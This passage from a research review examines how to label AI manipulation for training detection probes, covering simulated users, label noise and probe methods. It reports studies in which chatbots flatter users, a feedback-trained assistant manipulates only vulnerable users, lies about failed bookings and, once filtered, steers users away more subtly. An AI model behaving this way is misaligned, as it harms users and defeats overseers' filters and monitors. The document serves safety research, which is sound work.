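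This comparison is limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The independent judgement is also imperfect. It came within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels. It also rests on a single transcript, so it misses users who later regretted the advice and never told the chatbot.

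Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, avoided the problem of self-selected ratings by randomly assigning 2,405 people to flattering or more critical replies. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In another, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model. Those who got flattering replies in the chat were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and rated its replies more highly, by 9% according to the 2025 preprint of the same work. The community's verdict provides an independent standard for the imagined disputes, but nobody checked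 who was right in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have deserved the support.

Trust is also a poor substitute. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages for a week with a human and with a language model posing as one, both using romance scammers' methods. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% agreed to its request to try an app, a significantly higher rate than for the human. Labels based on trust would have marked the model as safer than the human, even though it was the more effective scammer.

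Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Labels from a single conversation would have recorded the initial appeal but missed its decline and participants' growing attachment.

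Asking users more specific questions may help a little. In Google DeepMind's policy experiment, the model produced manipulative cues at more than three times the rate under explicit steering, but participants rated its helpfulness almost the same, at 4.24 out of 5 with explicit steering and 4.25 without it. Their ratings of whether it had given a balanced and objective view differed more, at 3.50 with explicit steering and 3.70 without it. Participants apparently noticed some difference, but the gap is far too small to label individual conversations.

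### Testing text labels against average effects

Effect data can still be useful without a label for each user. Researchers can label replies by their text, then run a randomised trial to test whether the labelled tactic changes what people do on average. Akbulut and colleagues raise this possibility. If manipulative cues reliably predicted outcomes, developers could count cues before releasing a model to get some idea of its likely influence on users.

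Their own correlations were too mixed to support this, but a trial that randomised the cue would be a fairer test. Suppose 1,000 people see an honest sales pitch and another 1,000 see the same pitch with a false deadline added. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second buy, at least 100 people in the second group bought only because of the deadline. Nobody can tell which buyers these were, but the result supports using "false deadline" as a label for text that influences buyers dishonestly.

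Researchers could run a similar test on a manipulation probe by adding the direction it has found to a chatbot's activations and measuring the effect on people. Kirk and colleagues used such a direction, called a steering vector, to make their chatbot more or less relationship-seeking. They assigned its strength at random, so they could measure how each strength affected people. A failed test of a probe would be hard to interpret, though, because Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements showed that a direction can classify well and still have little influence on the model when added to its activations.

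The effect on people may not rise steadily with the strength of the behaviour either. People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions and less attached to the most extreme one. If manipulation works similarly, the replies with the highest probe scores could be too blatant to persuade many people. A researcher who expected effects to rise steadily with the score would then wrongly conclude that the probe had failed.

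Testing a text's effects on real people can support a label based on the text better than it can refute one. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a guilt appeal that changes nobody's mind is still an attempt at manipulation. An appeal that fails in a British policy debate may also succeed in an Indian one.

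## Labels produced with simulated users

Many studies of manipulation use simulated users to avoid harming real people. A single study may use several models to create the users, play them and judge the replies, and each supplies some of the labels. Some labels describe what happened in the conversation, while others only restate what a researcher wrote in a prompt beforehand.

### Which model supplies which label

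Williams and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, in four settings. In one, it was the booking assistant. In the others, it acted as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling or theft, advised people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, or answered political questions. Other models, or other copies of Llama-3-8B, handled the remaining tasks, such as simulating the users.

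| Part of the study | Model |
|---|---|
| Users' backgrounds and opening messages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Users' later messages | Llama-3-8B |
| Users' ratings of replies | Llama-3-8B, or GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting |
| Whether a user took the harmful action (advice setting) | GPT-4o-mini |
| Whether a reply was harmful, deceptive or manipulative | GPT-4o-mini |

The simulated user rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted something closer to the occasional thumbs-up that real users give, but models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only rarely. They therefore counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process. A thumbs-up in this data means that a conversation was rated higher than most others in its round, even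 if its rating was mediocre.

The effect labels in the advice setting are further removed from human behaviour. GPT-4o-mini estimated on a five-point scale how likely the simulated user was to take the harmful action, and a random draw based on this estimate decided whether they did. A label for a user who started gambling therefore depends on both GPT-4o-mini's estimate of how persuasive the conversation was and the random draw.

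### Targeting 2% of users

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues divided users into gameable ones, whom the assistant could lead by harmful means to give positive feedback, and non-gameable ones. They asked Claude to give the gameable users traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and to make the others independent. They also gave the model that rated the replies different instructions for each group. For users who overspent, they told it that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm that decision and that a non-gameable user wanted to hear the opposite. The researchers therefore chose which users were gameable, and the study doesn't show which real people would give in.

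Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the researchers kept a user's history and message the same and changed only his character traits. A trained assistant encouraged him to relapse into drug use when he had the gameable traits and argued against relapsing when he did not.

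The word "gullible" might have made targeting too easy, because its meaning is close to "gameable". The researchers therefore ran further tests in which half of the users were gameable but nothing described them as gullible. In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original descriptions. The researchers suggest that a model may take extra care with users described as gullible, and so would take longer to discover harmful replies that earn high ratings.

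In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the assistant could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

The colour test shows that an arbitrary detail about the user can work like a backdoor trigger, a comparison Williams and colleagues also make. But nobody planted this trigger on purpose, and the assistant learned to respond to it because it predicted which users would reward harmful replies.

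### What the filter missed

The researchers tried to prevent this behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. For the booking assistant, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this steering, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and had given hiding errors as an example of deception.

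GPT-4o-mini first filtered the assistant's replies by whether they were harmful, problematic and inappropriate. It also later judged steering by rating how far the assistant tried to talk the user out of booking, with instructions to count suggesting alternatives without mentioning the failed tool as a mild case. It could therefore pass a reply as harmless and still give it a positive label for steering. This is good evidence that judges, like human raters, should be asked narrow questions.

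It also shows a danger in using one judge both to filter training data and to label replies for a probe. If the developer asks the judge the same question both times, it is likely to give negative labels to the kind of manipulation it missed when filtering. The probe would then learn to treat the subtlest cases as normal.

### Detecting the reply or the user

The 2% result is a problem for training probes on such conversations. If gullible users almost always get harmful replies and independent users almost always get safe ones, a probe can separate the two classes from the user's description alone.

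In a toy example, activations have two entries. The first is 3 if the user's description suggests gullibility and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is safe. If the training data contains only harmful replies to gullible users, at (3, 1), and safe replies to independent users, at (0, 0), the difference of means is w = (3, 1). The remedy is to include both kinds of reply for each kind of user. The table shows how the flawed probe scores all four combinations.

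| User | Reply | Score | What this cell tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | Harmful | 10 | Whether the probe detects the targeted manipulation it was trained on |
| Gullible | Safe | 9 | Whether the user's description alone sets it off |
| Independent | Harmful | 1 | Whether it detects manipulation of people who don't seem vulnerable |
| Independent | Safe | 0 | Whether it raises false alarms in ordinary conversations |

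The flawed probe ranks a safe reply to a gullible user far above a harmful reply to an independent one. But it would still get an AUROC of 1.0 on a test set containing only the top and bottom rows. If the training set has equal numbers of all four combinations, the first entry has the same average for harmful and safe replies, so w = (0, 1) and the probe responds only to the reply.

A probe that detects only the type of user can score well even if some gameable users get harmless replies and some other users get harmful ones. With the proportions from the test with identical opening messages, 100 gameable users would get 75 harmful replies and 100 others would get 20, and this probe would have an AUROC of 0.78. Calculating AUROC separately for each type of user would reveal the flaw, because the probe would score 0.5 in both groups.

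Safe replies to gullible users and harmful replies to independent users are rarer and take some effort to produce. The assistant from before training can supply the safe replies, but if all the safe replies come from that version and all the harmful ones from the trained version, the probe may learn to recognize which version wrote the text. Researchers can also copy a harmful reply into a conversation with an independent user. This works for text labels but not for intent labels, because the model whose activations they record did not generate the reply in that conversation.

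The judge can bring the problem back if its labels depend on information about the user. For milder topics such as overeating and overspending, Williams and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o-mini didn't label encouragement harmful unless it also had evidence that the user was gullible. They estimated that without this information it would label at most about 85% of conversations harmful, even if the assistant always encouraged the user. The same reply could therefore be labelled positive in one row of the table and negative in another.

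A probe trained on the judge's inconsistent labels would partly detect the user's vulnerability. It is safer to hide the user's traits from the judge when it labels the reply, and to record vulnerability separately. Encouraging a dependent person to overspend is arguably worse than encouraging someone who will think it over, which could justify labelling the two cases differently. A developer who wants stricter treatment for vulnerable users can still get it by combining the reply's label with the vulnerability record.

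### One model as user and judge

For their benchmark, CogManip, Yue and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of the scenarios, and the researchers screened what it wrote. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user in all 13,000 dialogues and judged them.

The judge scored the assistant on the 15 manipulation strategies and, in the same answer, rated how well the user had resisted, from 0 (complete capitulation) to 1 (full independence). The researchers averaged both scores for each model in each of five types of scenario, which gave 65 pairs. The correlation was −0.89, so resistance was much lower where manipulation scores were higher. Yue and colleagues conclude that stronger manipulation has a greater impact on the user.

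This figure is weak evidence about real people. The simulated user's prompt specified a "30%–60% probability of wavering" whenever the assistant targeted its weaknesses, so the researchers had written part of the result into the instructions. The judge also rated resistance just after listing the assistant's tactics, so finding several serious ones may have made it more likely to rate the user as having given in.

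Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. Each of the 65 points averages 200 dialogues, which cancels out most of the variation between individual dialogues. For example, differences between the 65 groups might account for only 10% of the variation in each score, with manipulation and resistance perfectly negatively correlated across groups and unrelated within each group. The correlation would then be −0.10 across individual dialogues but about −0.96 across the averages.

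A comparison with human raters gave a much lower figure. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues for manipulation, and after the researchers adjusted for each rater's scoring habits, the correlation between human and GPT-4o scores was 0.459. GPT-4o's scores therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21). Noise in the human scores probably explains some of the gap. If half of their variation were noise, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only 0.71. But the comparison covered only manipulation scores, so it can't confirm that GPT-4o's resistance scores are right, let alone that a person would have resisted to the same degree.

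The results for individual strategies are another reason for caution, because resistance tended to be higher where assistants more often hid their aim by appearing neutral. This tactic may not work on GPT-4o, or it may work so subtly that the simulated user never visibly changes its mind and the judge counts this as independence. Having a different model rate resistance from the user's messages alone, and removing the instruction about wavering, would show how much of the −0.89 remains.

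### Persuasion probes trained on simulated conversations

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained linear probes on simulated conversations and tested them on human ones. The probes detect persuasion, which includes honest argument, but they depend on effect labels, as a manipulation probe might.

The training set had about 100 examples per class. In each, one model tried to persuade another, for example as a teacher who wants a school principal to adopt a new teaching method. The second model's instructions fixed the outcome. One principal had to start out sceptical, become increasingly convinced, and not reveal a decision until the fourth interaction. The label "persuaded" correctly records that the principal accepted. But the principal was supposed to accept regardless of how good the teacher's arguments were, so a probe can learn from such data what acceptance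 looks like, but not what causes it.

The researchers ran these conversations through a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which had written none of them, and trained the probes on its activations. They then tested the probes on two other datasets, DailyPersuasion and PersuasionForGood. DailyPersuasion consists of synthetic dialogues. In PersuasionForGood, one person asks another to donate part of their pay for the study to Save the Children, and the label records whether the second person decided to donate.

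On the synthetic dialogues, the persuasion probe did poorly for most of the conversation and reached a perfect AUROC only at the second-last turn. On the human conversations, which average 20 turns, it did best at turns 8 to 12 and became less accurate afterwards. In both cases, it did best around when the people or models announced their decisions. The simulated characters usually held out until the last turn or two, whereas people often agreed to donate halfway through, then discussed the details and said goodbye. In one conversation where the person refused, the probe's estimate rose again at the end when the two wished each other a nice day.

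The probe therefore seems to respond mainly to what the second person says about the decision, and to friendliness in general. It is useful for finding the points in a large set of logs where people changed their minds, but it wouldn't help flag a manipulative reply before the user has answered it.

The human test was also partly synthetic, because both test datasets contained too few refusals and GPT-4.1 wrote additional conversations in which persuasion failed. In PersuasionForGood, this meant that only refusals included machine-written conversations, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognizing machine-written text. Testing the probe only on human conversations would rule this out. AUROC can still be used when there are few refusals, although it becomes less precise when one class is small.

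Another of their probes classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on these labels with a kappa of only 0.33, so the researchers compared the probe with GPT-4.1 Nano instead. On most turns, the probe matched GPT-4.1 Nano's mix of strategies more closely than prompting the Llama model did. The probe therefore agrees fairly well with another language model, but both could be wrong. Agreement was much higher on whether persuasion had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.80 between GPT-4's labels and the actual outcomes in a check of 50 synthetic dialogues.

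### How simulated users differ from people

Several studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real ones. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were wordier, more uniformly polite and more cooperative than people. They volunteered information at the start, put up with the AI agent's mistakes and never showed real frustration. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

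*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the human customers in that comparison were also playing a role. The paper compares simulated customers with real purchases, and its more basic criticism is that common tests give the simulated user a fixed goal that it cannot decide against. In a study of manipulation, that decision is often what the effect label should record. Telling a simulator that it may leave doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper describes a Google dataset of 4,146 conversations about shopping for clothes, in which simulated users were prompted to quit if they became too annoyed but still behaved unrealistically.

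Effect labels depend on how users react to what the assistant does, so matching people on average isn't enough either. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes how often users object from how much this depends on what the assistant does. Suppose real users object to 30% of replies that challenge their opinion and 10% of replies that endorse it, while a simulated user objects to 20% of both. If the two kinds of reply are equally common, the real and simulated users all object 20% of the time on average, but only the real users' objections depend on the kind of reply.

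The researchers took real conversations, had simulators write the user's next message, and compared it with what the person actually wrote. When the assistant challenged the user's opinion, their main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less than people did and tended to repeat its request instead. It was much more likely to object when the assistant was factually wrong, and even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

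A simulated user that knows too much is a particular problem when labelling manipulation. It may recognise an invented statistic as false when most people would believe it, so researchers would label an effective tactic as harmless. One remedy in the study, a prompt that limited what the simulator was supposed to know, made it react to challenges again without stopping it from checking facts. Showing it examples of real users' messages did not help.

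A simulated user's habits of speech can also affect labels. In the customer-service study, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. A judge could easily mistake this for a sign that the user is starting to give in. Yue and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o as the simulated user, told their judge not to treat hesitation alone as a sign of manipulation.

The assistant may behave differently with simulated users as well. Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic policy dialogues alongside their experiments with people, and manipulative cues were more common in the synthetic ones under both explicit and non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. Even if every text label were accurate, the synthetic dataset would overstate how often the model manipulates people. The team also used some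 synthetic dialogues to check its LLM judge, so the judge's accuracy on real conversations may differ from the published figures.

LLM judges can't be relied on to notice unrealistic users. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave an average quality score of 0.851 to simulated users and 0.772 to a reference set of dialogues. The researchers attribute part of the gap to scoring that rewarded long conversations with many follow-up questions, and warn against concluding that the simulated users are more human. Direct comparisons work better. For *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers compared pairs of simulations with the original conversation and chose the simulation whose user behaved more like the real person. They agreed with an LLM judge on 80.5% of pairs when the judge's two scores differed by one point, and on 97.4% when they differed by at least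 three.

### Scale, ethics and control

Despite these problems, simulated users make some valuable experiments possible. Williams and colleagues used 128,000 different opening prompts. Doing the same with people would have meant repeatedly releasing an increasingly harmful therapy chatbot to the public, which would have been very expensive and hard to justify. Researchers can even simulate users who face addiction or financial ruin. Yue and colleagues also defend simulation because it exposed nobody to psychological harm.

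Researchers can also replay the same conversation with a simulated user, with and without a false deadline, which they can't do with a real person. If the simulated user buys in 45 of 100 runs with the deadline and 20 of 100 without it, the deadline raises that user's chance of buying by about 25 percentage points. This is a valid effect label for the simulated user, but it may not hold for real people.

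Replaying scenarios with different instructions for the assistant can also show what makes it manipulative. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its average score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points out of 10. When they told it to pursue a particular outcome, such as making the user more dependent, the score rose by 0.36. GPT-4o was the simulated user and the judge in every condition, so its habits are less likely to explain these changes than to explain differences between simulated and real users.

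Williams and colleagues argue that their main result doesn't depend on realistic users. They wanted to show that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, and a small share of real users who would reward harmful replies is enough for that. The 2% result makes this argument fairly strong. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real annotators, though in less serious situations.

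The argument applies to effect labels, because they record the simulated user's reaction. It doesn't apply to labels for whether the booking tool failed or whether a reply contains a false deadline, since neither depends on how realistic the user is. Those labels are sound, though real conversations may have shorter messages and ruder users than the ones the probe was trained on. Before training a probe on effect labels, researchers could pick a few tactics that are harmless enough to try on people, such as a false deadline for an invented product, and check in a randomised trial whether the tactics that move simulated users most also move people most.

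## How wrong labels change what a probe learns

Every way of labelling manipulation produces some wrong labels. How much they harm a probe depends less on their number than on whether they follow a pattern. Label errors are random if their probability depends only on the example's true class, as when raters miss one in five manipulative replies regardless of what the replies look like. They are systematic if their probability depends on something else about the example, such as its tone. Random errors mainly increase the amount of data a researcher needs, but systematic errors can make the probe detect something other than manipulation.

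### Random errors

Let r+ be the share of manipulative replies that raters label harmless, and r− the share of harmless replies that they label manipulative. If a reply has a probability p of being manipulative, given its activation, then its chance of getting a positive label is

(1 − r+)p + r−(1 − p) = (1 − r+ − r−)p + r−

If raters miss 40% of manipulative replies and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, a reply with probability p of being manipulative has a 0.5p + 0.1 chance of being labelled manipulative.

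| Probability that the reply is manipulative | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |

Both columns rise together, so ranking replies by their chance of a positive label also ranks them by their probability of being manipulative. This holds whenever r+ and r− add up to less than 1. The cut-off is less robust. A reply that is 70% likely to be manipulative has only a 45% chance of a positive label, so a probe with its cut-off at 50% would call it harmless. Solving the formula for a 50% chance of a positive label gives

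p = (0.5 − r−) / (1 − r+ − r−)

which is 0.8 in this example. If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.5. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, likewise concludes that one can learn the scores directly from noisy labels and that only the threshold is difficult.

If the classes are balanced and a share r of each is randomly mislabelled, the difference of means between the labelled groups is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2r. At a 20% error rate, the vector is 60% as long but points in the same direction. Unequal error rates or unbalanced classes change the multiplier but not the direction.

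A shorter vector is harder to distinguish from the chance variation in a finite training set, which doesn't shrink with the vector. To keep the same ratio of signal to chance variation at an error rate of r, a researcher needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2r)² times as many examples. At a 20% error rate this is 2.8 times as many, and at 40% it is 25 times as many.

Logistic regression offers less protection against wrong labels. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, describe a proof by Long and Servedio that random label errors can make a family of linear classifiers, including logistic regression, no better than guessing. An easy example with the wrong label changes the weights a lot because the classifier's prediction is far from the label. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large weights makes most standard methods robust to errors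 that are equally common in both classes. They also propose the "unhinged" loss, a close relative of the difference of means that is robust without such a penalty. But according to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), this loss can do no better than guessing even on perfectly labelled data that a line could separate. These failures are worst cases, so we can't infer from them which method would do better on a particular set of activations.

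### Correcting for known error rates

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to correct the training procedure itself. A classifier learns by minimising its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Write L+ for the loss on a reply if its correct label is positive, and L− if it is negative. The corrected loss replaces these with

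positive label: [(1 − r−)L+ − r+L−] / (1 − r+ − r−)

negative label: [(1 − r+)L− − r−L+] / (1 − r+ − r−)

With the error rates from the table, a positive label contributes 1.8L+ − 0.8L−, and a negative label contributes 1.2L− − 0.2L+. A manipulative reply is labelled positive 60% of the time and negative 40% of the time, so its average loss is exactly L+. The same calculation for a harmless reply gives L−. On average, the classifier therefore minimises the same loss as it would with correct labels. For logistic regression, the corrected loss is as easy to minimise as the original.

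A simpler version keeps the ordinary loss but gives the two labels different weights. Here the weights would be 0.65 for positive labels and 0.35 for negative ones, because a negative label is more likely to be a mistake. On one artificial dataset, both methods were over 88% accurate when 40% of the training labels were wrong. Both still need more data when more labels are wrong, because the main term in the researchers' error bound is proportional to 1 / (1 − r+ − r−) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

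The theory assumes that the error rates are known, although Natarajan and colleagues treated them as settings to tune in their experiments. For manipulation, a careful panel could estimate them by relabelling a sample. If the panel found 100 manipulative replies and the original raters had missed 40 of them, r+ would be about 0.4, give or take 0.1. This wouldn't work for contested replies, which may have no correct label to compare with. Estimating the rates may also be unnecessary, because random errors mostly affect the cut-off, and a developer could use the relabelled sample to set the cut-off directly.

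### Raters who go by tone

The correction also assumes that raters are equally likely to miss any manipulative reply. Suppose instead that they associate manipulation with a warm, flattering tone, so they miss 40% of the manipulative replies written in a plain tone and flag 40% of the harmless replies written in a warm one. There are 100 replies for each combination of tone and manipulation, so the two are independent.

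| Reply | Labelled manipulative | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and manipulative | 100 | 0 |
| Plain and manipulative | 60 | 40 |
| Warm and harmless | 40 | 60 |
| Plain and harmless | 0 | 100 |

Let each activation have two entries. The first is +1 for manipulative replies and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is +1 for warm replies and −1 for plain ones. Among the 200 replies labelled manipulative, the first entry averages (160 − 40) / 200 = 0.6 and the second averages (140 − 60) / 200 = 0.4. The averages for the other 200 are −0.6 and −0.4. The difference of means is therefore w = (1.2, 0.8), so the probe responds to tone as well as manipulation. Correct labels would give w = (2, 0).

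Only 80 of the 400 labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had been random, the probe would have learned (1.2, 0), with no weight on tone. More data would help in the random case, because any weight on tone would be due to chance and would shrink as the dataset grew. When raters go by tone, four million replies would give the same (1.2, 0.8) as four hundred. The weighted correction wouldn't help either, because raters miss 20% of manipulative replies overall and flag 20% of harmless ones, so both labels would get the same weight.

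This probe still ranks the four kinds of reply correctly, scoring plain manipulation at 0.4 and warm harmless replies at −0.4. But models may represent tone more strongly than manipulation. If the second entry were +2 or −2, w would be (1.2, 1.6), plain manipulation would score −2 and warm harmless replies would score 2. The probe would then raise false alarms about warm harmless replies and miss plain manipulation.

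Logistic regression does worse than the difference of means in this example. The raters never mislabel warm manipulation or plain harmless replies, so without a penalty on large weights, the weights for manipulation and tone both keep growing and become almost equal. If raters also mislabelled 5% of those two groups, the weights would settle at about 1.67 for manipulation and 1.27 for tone. The tone weight would then be 0.76 times the manipulation weight, compared with 0.64 times for the difference of means on the same labels.

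*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about AI agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent could learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent learns to give the answers the evaluator would approve, even when they are false. A linear probe is much simpler than such an agent and can copy only those mistakes that follow some direction in the activations. Tone probably follows such a direction, since Jaipersaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes could read sentiment from a model's activations, and their own persuasion probe responded to friendly goodbyes.

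### Wrong labels in real probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders make probes less sensitive to random label errors. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often name the features. The researchers took 113 yes-or-no datasets, flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random, trained probes on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested them on correct labels. On average, probes built on the autoencoder's features did no better than ordinary logistic regression at any error rate.

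The same researchers found a more realistic case in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority verdict of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Some of these differences may be the language models' mistakes, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels agreed with the language models about as often as those labels did, so it had not averaged out the labelling errors.

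A single feature from a sparse autoencoder was the most accurate on the sentences with apparently wrong labels. A probe using 128 features came second, and logistic regression on the full activations was clearly the worst. One explanation is that the labelling errors follow a pattern, which a probe with thousands of weights can fit more closely than one with few.

Many of the sentences that the probes classified as ungrammatical despite a "grammatical" label really were ungrammatical. A researcher could similarly recheck the manipulation labels that differ from a probe's output. This would find many random errors, but it would miss many of the warm harmless replies in the example above, because a probe that has learned the raters' habit will often give those replies the same wrong label.

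*Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) tested another way to handle suspicious labels, which was to discard them but still use the examples. This raised accuracy on data from a new source to 85.2%, from 83.2% for probes trained directly on the noisy labels. The gain is modest, and the method depends on identifying the suspicious labels.

Some labelling errors don't affect a probe's score. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* labelled examples by whether the prompt had told the model to lie, but in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model may have told the truth anyway. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe separated confirmed lies from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.998, and true answers given under an instruction to lie from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.999. The paper concludes that the wrong labels didn't degrade the probe. That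 is correct if the probe is meant to recognize the instruction, but if it is meant to recognize lies, the errors were completely systematic, because the labels always followed the prompt.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) studied labels that are wrong by rule. It trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a false rule when the prompt mentioned Bob. For addition, Bob's rule was to raise the first digit of the true sum by one. For product reviews, he called a review positive if it contained any of about 2,000 positive words, much as the raters above judge manipulation.

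Most of the probes learned from Alice's correct labels. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, difference-of-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.72 and logistic regression probes 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own answers. Probes trained on correct labels for easy questions therefore remained useful on harder questions where the model's output was unreliable.

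The reverse test is more informative about wrong labels. The researchers trained probes on Bob's labels and applied them to prompts that mentioned Alice. On questions where the two characters disagree, the probes tended to reproduce the errors they had learned from Bob's labels, even though the model was now giving Alice's correct answers. However, the researchers had trained the models to use Bob's rules, so the activations were bound to contain them. Human raters' mistakes may correspond less closely to anything in the activations, in which case a probe would learn only part of them.

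### A few careful labels or many cheap ones

If errors are random, it is often better to label more replies once than fewer replies several times. Suppose a researcher can collect 3,000 judgements from raters who each make errors on 11% of replies, as the film raters may have done. One judgement on each of 3,000 replies is worth about as much as 3,000 × 0.78², or 1,825, perfectly labelled replies. Three judgements on each of 1,000 replies reduce the error rate to 3.4%, but are worth only about 870 perfectly labelled replies.

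Systematic errors reverse this comparison. In the tone example, a probe trained on 50 correctly labelled replies per class would by chance have a weight on tone of about 0.2 in either direction. A probe trained on the raters' labels would have a weight of 0.8, however many of their labels it used. Real activations have thousands of entries in which chance patterns can appear, so 50 replies per class may be too few in practice, but adding more correctly labelled replies reduces the errors due to chance.

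Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how small the set of positives can be. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty compared with balanced training, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives had almost no benefit. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using generated spam to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

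This is encouraging for anyone who has a few well-documented cases of manipulation and a huge number of ordinary replies. The study shows that probes can learn from a few clean labels, but because the researchers removed examples that the model itself seemed to get wrong, it doesn't show that a few clean labels work better than many noisy ones. In a manipulation dataset, some of the replies labelled as ordinary would be manipulative ones that nobody noticed. If 2% of the negatives are manipulative and resemble the known cases, the difference-of-means vector becomes only 2% shorter. But if they went unnoticed because they are subtle, the probe will learn to treat subtlety as a sign of harmlessness.

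*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) directly compares label quality and quantity for fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights. Mallen and Belrose trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on labels from a small language model and then on accurate labels, assuming that the small model's labels cost a tenth as much. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to split the budget between the two kinds of label depended on the size of the budget.

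| Budget, in accurate labels | Best use |
|---|---|
| 64 or fewer | Cheap labels only |
| 256 to 512 | Many cheap labels, then some accurate ones |
| 1,024 or more | Accurate labels only |

The cheap labels probably contained systematic errors, since a model produced them, but they were still useful when money was short. The accurate labels could then correct some of what the fine-tuned model had learned from the cheap ones. A developer could similarly train a probe on crowd labels first and then refine its weights on expert labels. The budget thresholds at which cheap labels helped may not carry over to probes, because larger models needed fewer accurate labels and a probe has far fewer weights to learn than a fine-tuned model.

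### The choice of fitting method

The difference of means and logistic regression respond differently to label errors, so a researcher might hope to choose the safer one in advance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods for three behaviours on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested the probes on data unlike the training set.

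| Behaviour | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.722 |
| High-stakes situations | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 |

The reversal for sycophancy may be due more to the data than to the behaviour. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in their last word, so probes that averaged over all the tokens diluted the difference. None of the comparisons used deliberately wrong labels, so they don't show which method works better when some labels are wrong.

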